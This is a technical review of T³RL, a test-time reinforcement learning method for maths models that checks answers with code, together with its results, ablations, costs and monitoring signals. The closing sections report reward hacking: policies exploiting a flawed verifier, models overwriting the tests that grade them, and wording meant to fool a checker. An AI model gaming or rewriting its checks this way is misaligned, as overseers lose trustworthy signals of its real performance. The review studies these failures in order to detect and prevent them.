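3. An interpreter runs the 64 programs to decide which rollouts pass.
4. The weighted vote, with ω = 5, chooses the pseudo-label.
5. The training program keeps 32 of the 64 rollouts, rewards those that end in the pseudo-label and updates the policy with GRPO.

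Training goes through AIME 2024 80 times, AMC 30 times and MATH-500 10 times.

Dropping half the rollouts matters more here than in plain voting, because a checked vote can choose a rare answer. Suppose only 3 of the 64 rollouts end in the pseudo-label. If the program chooses which 32 to keep at random, there is a 12% chance that it drops all three. Every reward is then 0, and the question has no effect on the update. If it keeps exactly one of the three, that rollout has an advantage of +5.6, compared with +1.1 for each matching rollout when 14 of the 32 match the label. The few rollouts that match a rare label can therefore have a large effect on the update, whether the label is correct or is a wrong answer that passed the check.

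### Results on five small models

Liao and colleagues trained five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters separately on each benchmark, then graded four new attempts at each question used in training. T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons. Each cell shows accuracy before training, after TTRL and after T³RL.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 / 15.8 / 20.8 | 28.6 / 48.9 / 50.9 | 32.7 / 73.0 / 74.6 |
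| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2 / 3.5 / 4.1 | 0.6 / 28.6 / 30.7 | 7.7 / 63.2 / 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 / 36.4 / 40.0 | 12.5 / 71.7 / 74.2 | 50.4 / 88.4 / 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.8 / 7.5 / 8.3 | 4.2 / 16.9 / 19.9 | 4.4 / 40.0 / 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 / 13.3 / 17.1 | 19.4 / 31.3 / 34.2 | 43.9 / 61.6 / 63.3 |

On average, the check added 2.8 points on AIME, 2.5 on AMC and 1.7 on MATH-500. Liao and colleagues conclude that the check helps most on harder benchmarks, which is true of the averages but not of every model. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B gained less than a point on AIME, probably because they produced too few correct answers for the check to identify. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 0.2 points on each of the two easiest levels and 2.0 to 2.3 on the three hardest. The majority answer is usually right on easy problems, so the check seldom changes the label there.

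### How much comes from running code

T³RL adds both an interpreter and a second model, and the second model might help just by judging the answers. Liao and colleagues tested this on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the policy. The last column converts each score into correct answers out of 120 (four attempts at each of 30 problems).

| Source of the check | Accuracy | Out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
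| None (TTRL) | 15.8 | 19 |
| The policy itself, with code | 16.7 | 20 |
| 1.5B model, in words | 18.3 | 22 |
| 1.5B model, with code | 20.8 | 25 |
| 7B model, in words | 20.0 | 24 |
| 7B model, with code | 21.7 | 26 |

With the 1.5B checker, half of the 5-point gain came without running any code, and execution added the other half. Execution added somewhat less with the 7B checker. These differences amount to two or three answers, so the split is rough. Replacing the 1.5B checker with the 7B one added less than a point on each benchmark. A 0.5B checker made a 0.5B policy worse, so apparently the checker has to be good enough to write working programs, and extra size beyond that helps little.

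The policy's own checks were nearly useless for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but worked almost as well as external checks for the two larger models. Llama-3.2-3B reached 16.9% with its own checks and 17.1% with external ones, and Qwen3-4B reached 39.8% and 40.0%. Both larger models are trained to follow instructions, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is a base model, trained mainly to continue mathematical text. It probably writes fewer programs that follow the checking prompt, although nobody has counted them.

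Because the external checker scores only 1.7% on AIME by itself, Liao and colleagues argue that the policy is not simply learning mathematics from a stronger model. The self-check results support this argument. Still, a weak solver with an interpreter may compute answers that it couldn't reach in prose, so some of the gain may come from labels that rely on the interpreter's arithmetic.

A policy can also learn to check its own answers. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, trained one model alternately to solve problems and to verify solutions, using majority answers as the initial, noisy labels for verification. The model's accuracy at verifying its own solutions rose from about 55% to over 85%, and it beat other label-free methods by 4.7 to 5.9% on mathematics benchmarks. Such a checker improves along with the policy, but no outside evidence is available to correct a mistake that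 both roles make.

### Other benchmarks and logic puzzles

Liao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each benchmark and tested it on all three. The table gives accuracy after TTRL and after T³RL.

| Trained on | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 → 20.8 | 42.9 → 45.4 | 65.5 → 68.0 |
| AMC | 11.5 → 15.1 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 66.6 → 70.4 |
| MATH-500 | 10.8 → 14.7 | 43.2 → 45.7 | 73.0 → 74.6 |

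The check added 3.1 points on average when the test questions differed from the training questions and 2.9 when they were the same. This is good evidence that the check does more than help the policy settle on answers to particular test questions.

The top right cell is odd, though, because plain TTRL on 30 AIME questions, most of which probably had wrong labels, doubled accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.7% to 65.5%. The policy can hardly have learned that much mathematics from 30 questions. It must already have been able to solve many of the MATH-500 problems, and training seems to have taught it to present the solutions properly.

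The largest gain was on the knights-and-knaves puzzles, where Z3 checks the answers. A small Qwen model solved 52.1% of new two-character puzzles before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after T³RL.

Two features of these puzzles probably explain the size of the gain. A puzzle with two characters has only four possible answers, so wrong rollouts often give the same answer, which makes a majority vote less reliable. Also, when the translation is right, Z3 determines exactly whether an answer is possible, so its result is much closer to an answer key than the output of a Python program that may have used the wrong method.

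### Noise and low starting scores

A 5-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to only one and a half problems. Scores also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 2.1 points for TTRL and 1.6 for T³RL. The difference between single runs of the two methods would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so a 5-point difference would be suggestive but not conclusive.

The 15 wins are more convincing. If the check made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of winning all 15 would be about 1 in 33,000. They aren't independent, because the models share questions and a choice of settings, and for some baselines the March 2026 version of the paper uses published TTRL scores instead of rerunning TTRL. A small real advantage over TTRL is still the best explanation.

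The gains over the untrained models are much less reliable. The T³RL paper reports a starting score of 0.0% for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, but *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (2026) measured 23.3%, and *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured 24.8%. Qwen3-4B tends to write long solutions, so the 2,560-token limit probably cut many of them off before the answer. If so, learning to finish within the limit would account for much of the rise from 0% to 40%.

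*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports a different problem with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which falls into repetition in up to 40% of its MATH-500 outputs. The same paper reports that putting one worked example in the prompt, without any training, raised the 7B version's MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained for better reasoning should at least beat its untrained version when the untrained version is given such a prompt. These problems affect the comparison between T³RL and TTRL much less, because both start from the same model under the same limits.

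### Improvement from meaningless rewards

Some models improve even when rewards carry no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding majority answers added 27.1 points, and rewarding correct answers added 29.1. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards. TTRL also often failed to improve these models in the study.

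In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping rule, which can make common behaviour even more common. If the rule lets an update change a token's probability by at most 20%, a token with probability 0.9 can fall to the lower limit of 0.72 but cannot reach the upper limit of 1.08. The rule therefore restrains only decreases for that token, and random updates tend to raise its probability. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python without running it, and its answers are right far more often when it writes Python than when it doesn't (60.9% against 28.0% for the 7B model). Training with meaningless rewards raised the share of answers containing Python from 65% to over 90%.

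Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's text. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, 42% of AMC problems and 20% of AIME 2024 problems, but in none from AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view by analysing the layers through which Qwen2.5 retrieves memorised answers.

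The dispute is not settled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its authors believe was new to Qwen2.5-Math. According to *Checking the Checkers*, that study found that the clipping effect was too small to explain the gains and that other model families also improved. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), meaningless rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle, which suggests that the benefit depends on how well a model already handles the task.

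This is another reason to ignore T³RL's gains over the untrained Qwen models. Its gains over TTRL are stronger evidence, since clipping or remembered answers would help both methods. However, the usual checker is also a Qwen2.5 model and may have printed answers it remembered, which would make the check look better than it would be on new problems. The best evidence against this is that Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on AIME still rose from 13.3% to 16.9% when it did its own checks, with no Qwen model involved. Problems newer than all the models would provide a cleaner test, but none of the paper's three mathematics benchmarks consists of such problems.

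### Would the gain hold up elsewhere?

Similar gains are possible without running code. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TTRL-Guard, which uses no tools. On AIME 2024, its TTRL baselines are 13.3% for Llama-3.2-3B and 36.7% for Qwen3-4B, almost the same as in the T³RL paper. TTRL-Guard raised Qwen3-4B to 37.8%, less than T³RL's 40.0%, but one of its components alone raised Llama-3.2-3B to 20.3%, more than T³RL's 17.1%.

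Part of T³RL's advantage may also come from training on the same 30 questions 80 times, because Wilson and colleagues expect label errors to accumulate in such training but largely cancel out when the problems are varied.

That argument applies to short runs. *Checking the Checkers* describes a later study by members of the TTRL team in which every self-generated reward eventually collapsed on large training sets, the most stable ones by about 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. Zuo and colleagues now describe rewards without labels as particularly well suited to test-time training. An outside check might therefore help little early in a large run but much more later. Chen and colleagues used Lean proofs on a large training set and did about as well as training with reference answers,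 but a Python check passes far more wrong answers than a proof does.

Training on the test questions also matters. *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation* (2026) used TTRL to train Qwen3-4B on a separate training set, and the model scored 24.2% on AIME 2024, about what other papers report for the untrained model. T³RL's transfer results suggest that its check would still help when the training and test questions differ, but those results come from one 1.5B model.

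As of December 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated T³RL or tested it on a model above 4 billion parameters. Even Qwen3-4B can score well above T³RL's 40.0%. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* lists a version that reached 69.4% on AIME 2024 after 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. A policy that strong would make different mistakes, and a 1.5B checker might be unable to follow its solutions.

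### Giving the interpreter to the policy

Liao and colleagues also tested a variant called TTRL-Agent, in which the policy itself calls the interpreter during its rollouts and the majority vote runs over the results. It did worse than plain TTRL. They suggest that a wrong result may then come from bad reasoning or badly written code, and that a majority vote reinforces both kinds of mistake.

The same design works very well with an answer key. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on worked solutions in which code replaced hand calculations. During reinforcement learning, the model could pause to run code and read the output or error message before continuing. The reward was 1 for an answer that matched the key and −1 otherwise. The team gave no reward for code that ran, to avoid reward hacking, and excluded the interpreter's output from the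 update so that the model did not learn to imitate it.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions with code | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the tool | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with the tool | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The run with the tool took 400 steps, and the text-only run took 1,080. The policy also learned to repair its own code, for example by defining a missing function after an error message.

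ReTool had an answer key, but it also had a far larger model than TTRL-Agent and a round of fine-tuning in tool use, so the answer key may not explain the difference between them. Small size alone probably doesn't prevent a model from learning to use tools. In *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to use them and reached 11.9% on AIME 2024. Training one model with the tool under both kinds of reward would show whether the answer key is responsible.

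The choice also depends on how people will use the model. A ReTool policy needs an interpreter whenever it solves a problem, but a T³RL policy does not. If an interpreter will be available and the problems have reference answers, ReTool's results strongly support giving the interpreter to the policy. Without reference answers, the evidence so far favours keeping it in the checker.

### What the checks cost

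With 64 rollouts per question, the checks add 61% to the tokens and 26% to the training time. Almost all of this goes into writing the programs, since running them takes less than 1% of the time. Fewer rollouts can more than make up for it:

| Method | AIME 2024 | Tokens | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL, 64 rollouts | 15.8 | 365,000 | 324 |
| T³RL, 16 rollouts | 20.0 | 147,000 | 126 |
| T³RL, 32 rollouts | 20.8 | 293,000 | 218 |
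| T³RL, 64 rollouts | 20.8 | 586,000 | 406 |

Sixteen checked rollouts scored higher than 64 unchecked ones and used 60% fewer tokens. The table doesn't include TTRL with 16 rollouts, which would use about 91,000 tokens. If that run also scored near 15.8%, the saving would come from using fewer rollouts, and the check would have added tokens in return for better accuracy. Either way, 16 or 32 rollouts look like a better choice than 64.

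Developers can also skip training and check answers only when someone asks a question. Liao and colleagues compared this approach with taking a single answer from a trained model. T1, a method by Kang and colleagues, filters solutions with code before ranking them.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T³RL, one answer | 20.8 | 50.9 | 74.6 | 1,630 |
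| Vote of 16, untrained | 19.2 | 49.4 | 65.0 | 61,000 |
| Checked vote of 16, untrained | 20.8 | 51.5 | 65.5 | 96,000 |
| T1, 16 solutions, untrained | 20.0 | 52.1 | 66.3 | 200,000 |

On AIME and AMC, a checked vote over 16 answers matches the trained model, which is clearly ahead only on MATH-500. The token counts need some caution, because 16 answers of 1,630 tokens each would total about 26,000 tokens, not 61,000.

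The table also leaves out the compute used for training. Eighty passes over 30 questions make 2,400 visits, each with 16 checked rollouts, so training uses as many rollouts as 2,400 checked votes, and the updates take more compute on top of that. For someone who only wants answers to those 30 questions, voting takes about 1/80 as much compute. Training is worthwhile when the model will answer thousands of similar questions.

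### What to monitor

The training program can record three useful quantities without an answer key, but how to interpret them depends on a fourth, accuracy on the labelled sample kept out of training.

| Quantity | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers per question | falls while accuracy is flat | the policy is settling on wrong answers |
| Share of rollouts that pass | falls towards zero | programs crash, or answers ignore the question |
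| Share of rollouts that pass | rises faster than accuracy | the checker repeats the policy's mistakes, or the policy exploits it |
| Flip rate | falls to zero while accuracy is low | large wrong majorities outvote the check |
| Accuracy on the labelled sample | falls while the training reward rises | the labels have become misleading |

A falling number of distinct answers or a falling flip rate is normal when accuracy is rising, because correct rollouts agree with one another.

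The share of passes is especially important because T³RL's vote cannot stop a policy that has begun to answer 0 to every problem. A competent checker would fail most of these answers, but each rollout would still keep one vote, so 0 would win and every rollout would earn full reward. A low share of passes would reveal the collapse, but the reward would not.

In Wilson and colleagues' majority-vote run, some of these signs appeared within 20 steps. The gap between the average reward and true accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, while it stayed at 9 to 10 in their run with reference answers. The share of rollouts with a readable final answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20, although the accuracy of the majority answer stayed flat.

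Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. *Checking the Checkers* cites results from the TTRL-Guard paper, pooled over three models, in which training lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. The labelled sample should include several rollouts per problem, so that one can count the problems for which no rollout gives the correct answer any more. If that number grows, it may be worth buying some labels. In another study in the same survey, reference answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

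### Policies that exploit the check

There is little direct evidence that policies exploit code-based checks in mathematics, but related experiments show how it could happen. *Checking the Checkers* describes arithmetic tasks in which Egashira and colleagues planted a flaw in the verifier. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a sound verifier. When the trigger word worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

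The closest case to a code check is Countdown-Code, a test environment based on an arithmetic puzzle. The model being trained can overwrite the tests that grade it. According to the survey, two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. In another experiment, six models first learned from example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

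A T³RL policy has fewer opportunities to game the check. It can't edit the check program, and if one rollout's wording leads the checker to print its answer, every other rollout with the same answer earns the same reward, so training favours the answer more than the wording. But the checker reads the whole rollout, so wording that often produces passes could spread if it usually appears with winning answers. Nobody has reported this in T³RL.

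A simple test is to take wrong rollouts from the labelled sample, add a sentence such as "a computer has confirmed this result", and check them again. If more of them pass than before, the checker is vulnerable to such claims. The safest fix is to show the checker only the problem, or only the problem and the final answer.
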